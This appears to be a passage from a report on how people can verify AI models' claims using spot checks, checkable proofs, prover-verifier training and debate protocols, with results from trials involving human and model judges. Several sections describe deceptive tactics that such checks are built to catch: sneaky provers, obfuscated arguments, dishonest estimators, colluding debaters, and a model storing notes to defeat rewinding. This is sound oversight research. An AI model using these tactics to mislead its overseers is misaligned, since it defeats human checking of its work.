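The number of checks needed depends mostly on what share of the listed steps must be wrong if the claim is false. The table assumes that an honest model always supplies adequate material.

| Requirements that fail if the claim is false | Reliability of the person per check | Passes needed | Chance that a true claim survives, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
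| 1 in 20 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 14 | 87% |
| 1 in 5 | 90% | 16 | 19% |

When only one of 20 requirements fails, the organiser needs 59 random draws to reduce her chance of missing it to 5% or less (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), nearly three times as many checks as going through the whole list. Some of the extra checks are repeats, but even without repeats she would have to check 19 of the 20. She should check them all. If each check is 99% reliable, she will miss the single fault at most 1% of the time, and a true claim will pass all 20 checks about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

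Sampling is worthwhile when any error that matters must affect a large share of the list. If a false claim breaks at least a fifth of the requirements, 14 passed checks are enough whether the list has 20 entries or 20,000. An official could therefore use a sample to rule out widespread errors in a long set of records, but not to rule out a single clash.

Human mistakes barely change the number of checks a claim must pass, but they can cause many more true claims to be rejected. Lowering reliability from 99% to 90% adds only two checks, yet the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives falls from 87% to 19%. Even 99% reliability may not be enough. If the organiser wants to reject at most 10% of true claims, she can use only 10 checks (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but she needs 14 to meet the limit on false acceptances. No review length meets both targets, and a longer review would only reject more true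 claims, so she needs better checks or better tools.

Reliability of 99% is a demanding assumption. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes a collection of over 5,000 AI-written proofs, with a human baseline of 90.4% accuracy in judging whether a proof was correct. Comparing two schedule entries is much easier than judging a whole proof, but many steps in a written argument are not much easier.

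Zhang and colleagues give a harder case. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs a check for a room conflict and another for a speaker conflict. With a 5% limit and 90% reliability, the organiser needs 332 passes, far more than the 20 rounds they allow her.

She may also want to follow up on something suspicious instead of drawing at random. The protocol allows this if she decides in advance how often to draw at random, but if she finds no fault, only the random draws are certain to count toward the guarantee. If she draws at random one time in five and follows her suspicions otherwise, the number of passes she needs rises to 1,663. She may find a real fault much sooner by following her suspicions, and a single fault is enough to reject the claim.

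### Where the bounds have to come from

The values of q and c must hold even when the model is trying to mislead. This is manageable for q because the organiser writes the list and makes the draw herself. The value of c is harder to justify because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes reviewers more likely to make mistakes. The average success rate of past reviewers is therefore not enough to establish how reliable the next one will be.

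Zhang and colleagues' matrix example shows how much the result depends on c. By their formulas, the false acceptance rate is at most 3.3% for the five randomised checks and 6.2% for the full multiplication. If they had assumed half the mental load for the full multiplication, it would have met the 5% limit too.

No people have tried the protocol yet. *Trust but Verify* (2026) ran a looser version between AI models, in which one model defends its answer and another challenges the weakest part of the defence. The second model carries out no prescribed checks and keeps no evidence value, so the protocol's guarantees do not apply. Zhang and colleagues use these runs to test whether answers that the second model accepts without revision are more often correct.

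The check worked less well on harder questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions, 94% of the answers it accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 51% of the rest. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did no better than chance, with Haiku accepting 32% of the false initial answers and 25% of the true ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the questioner, accepted 37% of the false answers and 73% of the true ones. This difference is useful for sorting answers, but an official could not rely on a check that more than a third of false answers pass.

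### Proofs that spread an error everywhere

Random checks work badly on the schedule because they can easily miss a single fault among many sound entries. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes the proof in a redundant form so that any error affects a large share of the entries and a few random checks will find it.

The basic idea is to check whether a random group of requirements contains an odd number of failures. The 20 requirements form about a million possible groups (2²⁰). If the schedule has no faults, no group contains an odd number of failures. If even one requirement fails, exactly half of the groups do, because adding that requirement to a group, or removing it, always switches the count between odd and even. Checking one random requirement finds a single fault one time in 20, whereas checking one random group reveals it half the time, and checking five random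 groups reveals it about 97% of the time. Freivalds' test for matrix products relies on the same effect.

The organiser cannot count the failures in a group without checking its members, so the model has to supply the answers, and it could write "even" everywhere. The actual constructions prevent this. The model must write out a large table of sums computed from its proposed solution before the verifier chooses its random checks. Some of those checks test whether the entries agree with each other. For example, the entries for two groups determine the entry for their combination. A table that breaks these rules in many places soon fails, and one that breaks them in only a few is close enough to a table that follows them everywhere for the remaining checks to work.

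In 1992, computer scientists proved that every claim with a quickly checkable certificate also has a proof that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof of a true claim always passes, while anything the model offers for a false claim fails at least half the time. Five independent rounds therefore reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most about 3%.

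A person could not make sense of such a proof, because each entry combines many scattered pieces of the solution and none describes a particular speaker or room. The simplest construction is also far too long to write out. For the official's timetable, which has 4,280 variables, it would have about 2 to the power of 18 million entries. Much shorter versions exist, but their entries are just as meaningless to a reader. A program has to choose which entries to check and do the arithmetic. Before that, somebody has to turn the claim into a formal statement, and an argument about whether two exams in a day tire candidates has no obvious formal version.

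The official can still apply the principle by asking for material in which one error would show up in several places. If the staffing plan gives totals by hall, by day and by school, one wrong figure conflicts with three totals. This works better against careless errors than deliberate ones, since a model could change the totals to match.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In an early attempt at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had received about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. Training alternated between two phases:

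1. The small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

The next round added the new sneaky solutions to the verifier's training, so the same trick rarely worked twice. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and a father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five to get Shawna's and reached 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so someone checking only the multiplications would have accepted it.

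The researchers then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. For comparison, they had also trained a prover only to get the right answers. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the original model's. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

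The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Verifier size also seemed to matter. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the solutions were hard for people to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

The evidence on false acceptance is weaker. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design was flawed. If the result holds, the training produces both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at deceiving people. The experiment also used only one set of fairly easy problems, and training required the correct answers. Nobody would have such answers for the cases an official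 finds hardest, so a model trained on easier cases would have to keep writing checkable solutions when it reached the hard ones.

### Later work on checkable solutions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended these games to one or more provers and tested them on a toy graph problem and on checking code. Self-Proving Models (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) keep the verifier in use after training. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trained model has to convince a fixed, manually specified verifier of each answer. The limit on how often the verifier accepts false answers then holds for every possible prover, but the model's success with true answers is only an average over a range of questions.

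The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that it arose because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two jobs by training one model to solve problems and then a "translator" to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model they trained in the older way got only 22.3%.

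Kim and Lee used small, old models. They point out that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. They did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. A translator also passes on the solver's mistakes. Its training discourages it from making wrong answers convincing, but an official would need evidence that this works when people check the answers.

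Ordinary reasoning models get no such training, and greater accuracy does not make their reasoning more useful to weaker readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning of 12 open models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate open model, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness. Any tendency for more accurate models to rank lower was weak, since Kimi-K2-Thinking, also one of the most accurate, ranked first.

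The Kimi model's reasoning was also among the longest and most repetitive. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning and ranked only seventh for usefulness. An official who asks for a brief justification may therefore not get the steps she needs to check it. In mathematics and logic, Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning that helped small models reach the answer also helped weak models verify it. The link was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts, which a reader has to look up even when the steps are clear.

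## Having a second model attack the argument

A random check of one step finds the single fault in a 50-step argument one time in 50. The official would do much better if somebody who could follow the whole argument told her where to look. She could ask a critic, a second AI model that examines the first one's answer and reports any faults it finds. But a critic can also object to a sound step, and she may not be able to tell that the objection is wrong. The first model should therefore be able to answer the objection, the critic to respond to that answer, and so on.

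### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this exchange into a game:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

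Suppose the first model claims that the board can staff a ten-day season. Its opponent objects that two invigilators have 20 minutes to get from one hall to another on the second Tuesday. The first model replies that the board's van makes the trip in 15. The opponent answers that the van is out delivering papers that morning, and the official finds the delivery in the van's log. She can reject the argument without reading the rest of its 40 pages.

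Debates can stay short because they follow one line of objections and ignore the others. If an argument has 50 necessary steps, an opponent wins by refuting any one of them, and a model that abandons its point to start a new argument loses. These rules work better when every step is necessary than when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence together, since refuting one of ten weak indications proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that models state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the model overstated it.

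The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit everything the judge could check, so the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two players describe a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest player says that a green spot is a cat's eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass, but if it were, there should also be green above or below it. Irving and colleagues call the premise an empirical question, and later experiments have tested it with human and model judges.

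Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train models. If honesty is the best strategy in a debate, models trained to win should learn to give honest answers, and users could then accept those answers without running a debate. The official instead wants to use debate to rule on one case.

### What perfect debaters could settle

With a single model, a judge can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" has a certificate. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle questions in coNP too. If the first model claims that the 214 exams do not fit into 18 sessions, the opponent can refute this by producing a timetable that fits them in. A perfect opponent would find such a timetable if one existed, so if it produces none, the claim is true.

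Debates with more rounds can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate between perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long the computer takes. It includes all of NP and coNP.

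Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can rule on such a large computation. Suppose a model claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must give separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so it has to inflate at least one of them to reach 26, say by claiming 11 for the upper half. The opponent picks that half, and the model must split it again. After at most seven splits, the model is defending the claim that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge checks only that number. A hundred splits would be enough for the numbers up to 2^100, which is about 10^30. If the model's original count is right, it can give the correct count at every split, and the opponent never has a false one to pick.

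The result relies on several assumptions:

- Both models play perfectly, however much computation this takes. In the counting game, an honest opponent has to know the correct count for every range.
- The models really are opponents, and do not cooperate to mislead the judge.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure and never makes a mistake.
- The question is precise enough for that procedure to settle the last disputed point.

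A real opponent's failure to find an 18-session timetable is therefore only evidence that none exists. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also describe a problem with forecasts that involve chance. A model could simulate the exam season day by day and have every invigilator stay healthy throughout. Each person's good health on each day is plausible, so the opponent can't point to a false step, but a whole season without illness is very unlikely.

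### Cross-examination

Cross-examination needs only one exchange, rather than the many rounds of the counting game, because the model writes out every step in advance. Suppose the model claims that the season needs 1,140 invigilator shifts, and supports this with a running total over 400 rows, one for each hall in each session. The opponent points to row 263, where the total goes from 741 to 755 although the hall needs only four people. The official checks the addition in that row and how many people the hall needs, then rejects the total.

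*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read in such an exchange. It represents the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The judge knows the circuit and can look up the circuit's inputs.

1. The model writes down the value of every gate.
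2. The opponent either accepts the computation or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, this name takes log₂(s) bits.
3. The judge reads the name, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, which adds three bits.

The judge therefore reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a billion (2^30) gates, that is about 33 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds just one more. The method works because the result is right if every gate follows from its inputs, so a wrong result means that at least one gate is wrong. If the model has made no mistake, any gate the opponent names will pass the check.

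The saving extends to essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently. The judge may have a long checking procedure of her own, but the model can write that out as a circuit too, and the opponent can point to a step in it. The number of bits she reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is close to the minimum, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input.

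### Bits are not minutes

The judge reads only thirty-three bits, about as much data as four typed characters, but that count is a poor measure of how hard her work is. It also leaves out the billion values that the model has to write and the opponent has to search. The proof assumes that both have unlimited computing power.

A person also has to rule on steps in a written argument, which can be much harder to check than gates. For example, checking whether researchers were right to exclude 12 students from a study could take an hour and require a statistics degree. Somebody could try to break that step down into gates, but they would then have to confirm that the circuit correctly represents the claim. Formal statements in Lean have to be checked against the original claim in the same way.

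People can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics: the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these words can see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The opponent must name the first faulty step, so it cannot dispute the premises later. But Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since a step can look logical and still hide a flaw.

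The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. A single misread bit could reverse her ruling, and rereading the bits does not help if she has misunderstood a step.

### When the opponent cannot find the fault

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument made of many plausible steps where neither the judge nor an honest expert can find the faulty one.

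A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest model claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Its opponent can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But the opponent can't tell which, because knowing where the factors lie would be progress toward factoring the number. After 20 rounds of splitting, the debate can end in any of about a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. If the ranges are equally likely to contain one, the opponent's guesses will lead to a false claim at most about twice in a million debates.

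Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They also give a general recipe that leaves no such clue. Suppose it is false that the board can staff the season. The model picks a statement that it considers about 50% likely, such as "at least 70 invigilators will be free on the second Friday". It then makes two claims:

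- At least 70 invigilators will be free on that Friday.
- If at least 70 are free on that Friday, the board can staff the season.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If 70 people are free, the second is false, because the board still cannot staff the season. If they are not, the first is false. The model can now split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds it has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and it does not need to know which.

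An honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false can only say that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument for a true claim. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a model that rates every step as very likely correct, and an opponent that claims there is a mistake somewhere but can't locate it. If she sides with such opponents, she will reject every long sound argument, and if she sides against them, she will accept obfuscated ones.

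Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. In two examples, the honest side's argument already had around 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. To rule for the honest side on the smallest parts, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for faults in the dishonest arguments, so the experiments do not show how often a determined expert would find them.

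The problem drastically limits what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may also use random checks. The debaters must be able to write out the entire proof. The judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. These are the same arguments she could have checked by sampling.

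### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to forbid arguments with unwritten steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out rules under which an honest model can win with limited computation, whichever side it argues. "Doubly efficient" means that the debaters and the judge both have a feasible amount of work.

The model must write out its full argument in steps that a person could judge. The fault in a false argument then lies somewhere in the text, and an opponent can find it by checking every step, without solving the original problem. The official still looks only at the disputed step. The trick with RSA-2048 fails because the model would have to list more than 10^300 possible factors one by one.

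The drawback is that short debates can no longer stand in for very long arguments. In the later paper on prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works, well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An argument with fifty steps about staffing would be manageable. But when an expert reaches a conclusion through years of experience, there may be no argument for it that a layperson can follow, or only one that is too long to write.

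### Asking for probabilities instead of a fault

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the short debates but no longer requires the opponent to find the fault. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

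1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the main claim would hold. The prover gains or loses depending on how this compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
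5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

In each round, the prover's reward is

weight × direction × (outcome − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover outputs "too low", −1 if it outputs "too high" and 0 if it outputs "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. If the estimator outputs 40% and the prover outputs "too low", the prover gains 0.6 when the outcome is true and loses 0.4 when it is false, before weighting. The estimator receives the opposite amount. The prover also gets a small opening reward if its answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

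Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. These estimates are consistent because one subclaim is certain to be false. The official then checks whichever subclaim the prover picks. If the prover called the estimate "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. "Too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument, and it has lost its opening reward by giving the wrong answer.

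If a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either contradict itself in a later round or give a low probability to a true subclaim. An honest prover with the correct answers can trace the error through successive subclaims until the estimator contradicts itself or a person checks the last one. Later rounds have larger weights, so the prover's gains there outweigh its earlier losses.

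### The stability condition

This works well only if small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is as unstable as a ten-part argument can be. Suppose all ten are true, but a dishonest estimator reports that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points, but together the estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false, which is an error of 100 points. The conclusion's error is ten times the error on each subclaim, so ρ is 10.

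A conclusion that rests on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To deny the conclusion, an estimator would have to lower its probability for each favourable study by 25 percentage points, so ρ is only 4, even with 60 subclaims.

The difference matters because the weights depend on ρ. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), and training needs roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. Five levels would require about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. Picking one of ten subclaims at random at every level would also take about 100,000 debates, so the method has no advantage over random selection for the least stable arguments.

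Instability does not help a dishonest prover, because an honest estimator can still keep the prover's average reward low. It only makes true claims harder to defend when their arguments are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where every step has to be right, and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

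An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined as authors found the error and corrected it in July 2026. So even a published argument for a review method can contain a fault that its authors miss.

### What prover–estimator debate leaves open

The official could not rely on the outcome of a single debate, because the theorem concerns average rewards over many questions. It shows that a prover trained under these rules does best by answering correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell from one exchange who is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider an average-case guarantee necessary.

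The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find it. The proof's construction starts from equal probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. The resulting estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so training has to find the estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each change to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong estimator.

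"Moderately more" can still be a lot, because the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if the prover splits its argument into very few subclaims at a time.

Finally, an honest prover needs at least one stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, and nobody knows which important questions have one. The guarantee also assumes that the human judgment in the last round is correct, so consistent human mistakes would distort the training.

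### Rewinding one model

A debate helps only if one of the two models argues for the truth. If both miss the same error, or cooperate against the judge, neither raises the objection she needs to hear. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that for some computations a judge needs only one untrusted model, but its methods give the judge much more work than debate does.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce this work by rewinding the model between questions. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. Unlike a human witness, the model then answers the second question with no memory of the first.

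Rewinding a dishonest model to the same saved state before each question stops it from adjusting its answers to fit each other. Suppose it has exaggerated the number of invigilators available on Monday. If the official asks for the total and then for the number in each hall, the model can inflate the hall figures to match. If she rewinds it before every question, each answer depends only on the saved state and that question, as if the model had written down all its answers beforehand. Probabilistically checkable proofs provide the same protection by making the model write out an enormous table before the checks begin. With rewinding, the model never has to send the table, because a program can ask for the few entries it needs.

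Barnes and Christiano had already used saved copies for a narrower purpose, to deal with debaters that use an ambiguous word early on and later choose whichever meaning suits them. Their rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it used the word, so the copy's answers can't depend on how the debate continued.

### What human judgments do in the rewinding protocol

Many computations that people want to check depend on judgments that no program can reproduce. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. They treat a person as an oracle, a source that answers small questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A database can also be an oracle.

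Earlier work had proved that efficient checking is impossible for some computations that use an oracle. Guan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. Suppose the exam board has 10,000 written comments from candidates, and a model reports a conclusion that would hold even if the model had misread up to 10% of them.

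1. The model records what a person would say about each comment, and computes its conclusion from these records.
2. A program uses rewinding to check that the conclusion follows from the records, without reading all of them.
3. The program picks 18 comments at random, and the official judges them herself.
4. She rejects the conclusion if any of her judgments differs from the model's record.

If the conclusion is false but follows from the records, more than 1,000 of them must be wrong, and a check of 18 random comments will miss all the wrong records at most about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). Allowing for errors in step 2 as well, Guan and colleagues prove that a false conclusion passes at most one time in three, even if the model has unlimited computing power. Three independent runs reduce this to about 4% and require 54 human judgments out of a possible 10,000. An honest model always passes,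 and its work grows in proportion to the size of the original computation.

In a test, a small image classifier stood in for the person. The largest computations required about 67 million calls to the classifier, while the checker needed a median of 80 calls to keep the chance of a false acceptance below one in a trillion. The model's work took about 60 times as long as just running the computation.

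The test used simple majority votes, and Guan and colleagues point out that the checker could have sampled some of these votes itself, without any model. Likewise, if the board only wants to know whether most comments are complaints, the official can read 50 of them. The method becomes useful when the computation does more than count the judgments, such as using one answer to decide which record to examine next.

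Requiring robustness excludes many of the official's cases, such as a timetable that a single clash would make invalid. Rewinding does not remove this weakness of sampling.

The guarantee that an honest model always passes also assumes that people answer consistently. An official who agrees with each entry in an honest record 95% of the time would reject it in about 60% of runs. Allowing a few mismatches would help but require more checks and a new calculation of the error rates.

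Rewinding must also erase any record of earlier questions that the model could use. Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the judge does not restore. An AI agent that can write files or send messages might leave itself such notes. An official who uses the model through a company's website cannot save or restore its state, so she would have to trust the company to do it.

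## What trials with human and model judges have found

The guarantees for debate assume ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Trials with real judges better show what the official could expect if two models argued about her staffing plan. Most of these trials compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The results depend largely on what the judge lacks, which may be access to a text that only the debaters can read, knowledge of the subject, or the skill to check an argument.

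### When the judge cannot read the source

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The debaters were also people, most of them from New York University's debate team. In a second setup, called consultancy, a single person defended an answer picked at random, so half the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

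Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with models as debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument and submitted the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

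| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than its opponent. The judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

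These results depended on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not detect the invention. In a dispute about staffing, the judge would need the van's log and the enrolment list to check claims in the same way.

### When the judge sees everything but is less able

The official can read all 40 pages of the staffing plan, but she lacks the time and skill to check them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. For some of their nine sets of questions, they hid an article from the judge, but for others, in subjects such as mathematics and logic, they gave the judge everything the debaters had.

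Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But when nothing was hidden from them, they did little or no better with a debate than when they answered on their own. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

Some of the gain in the hidden-text trials therefore probably came from debaters sharing passages that the judge needed. If the judge already has all the facts, a debate can help only through its arguments, and these judges made little use of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that lack of practice also matters, since developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

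A consultant who has to defend a random answer is also a weak baseline. For a fairer comparison, Kenton and colleagues separately analyzed sessions in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When the model had no opponent, judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. When it had one, they rejected far more of its wrong choices but also more of its right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent when nothing was hidden from the judges. When an article was hidden from them, they were more accurate overall without the opponent.

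So adding an opponent may mainly replace false acceptances with false rejections. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read explanations for both sides of a claim showed the same pattern.

### People with opinions of their own

People judging a dispute often already have a view on it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half the judges broadly accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued its case over three rounds, citing sources. The judges could ask it questions, and they gave an answer before and after each session.

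Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, in which the consultant was again wrong about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy on COVID-19 came from people who accepted the consensus. They gained about seven points from debates and lost about seven from consultancies. Sceptics improved with both, and although they did 4.7 points better with debate, that difference could be due to chance. The two groups scored almost the same on these specific claims before the debates, at 64% for people who accepted the consensus and 62% for sceptics.

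The consultancy average hides large differences between sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

Thus, when a single model argued for a falsehood, about half of the judges who had initially been right gave up their answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that models persuaded people of falsehoods as easily as of truths when those people had little confidence in their own answer. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. An official who rules on a case she could not have solved will usually lack that confidence.

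### The trial with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these trials with human judges. It analysed answers from 507 people about ten scientific and technical developments that few people follow. On supersonic aircraft, for example, participants first said whether such aircraft exist, then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded some research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

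Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The other participants took part in different experiments, so these figures exclude them.

Another 80 people questioned a single model instead. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

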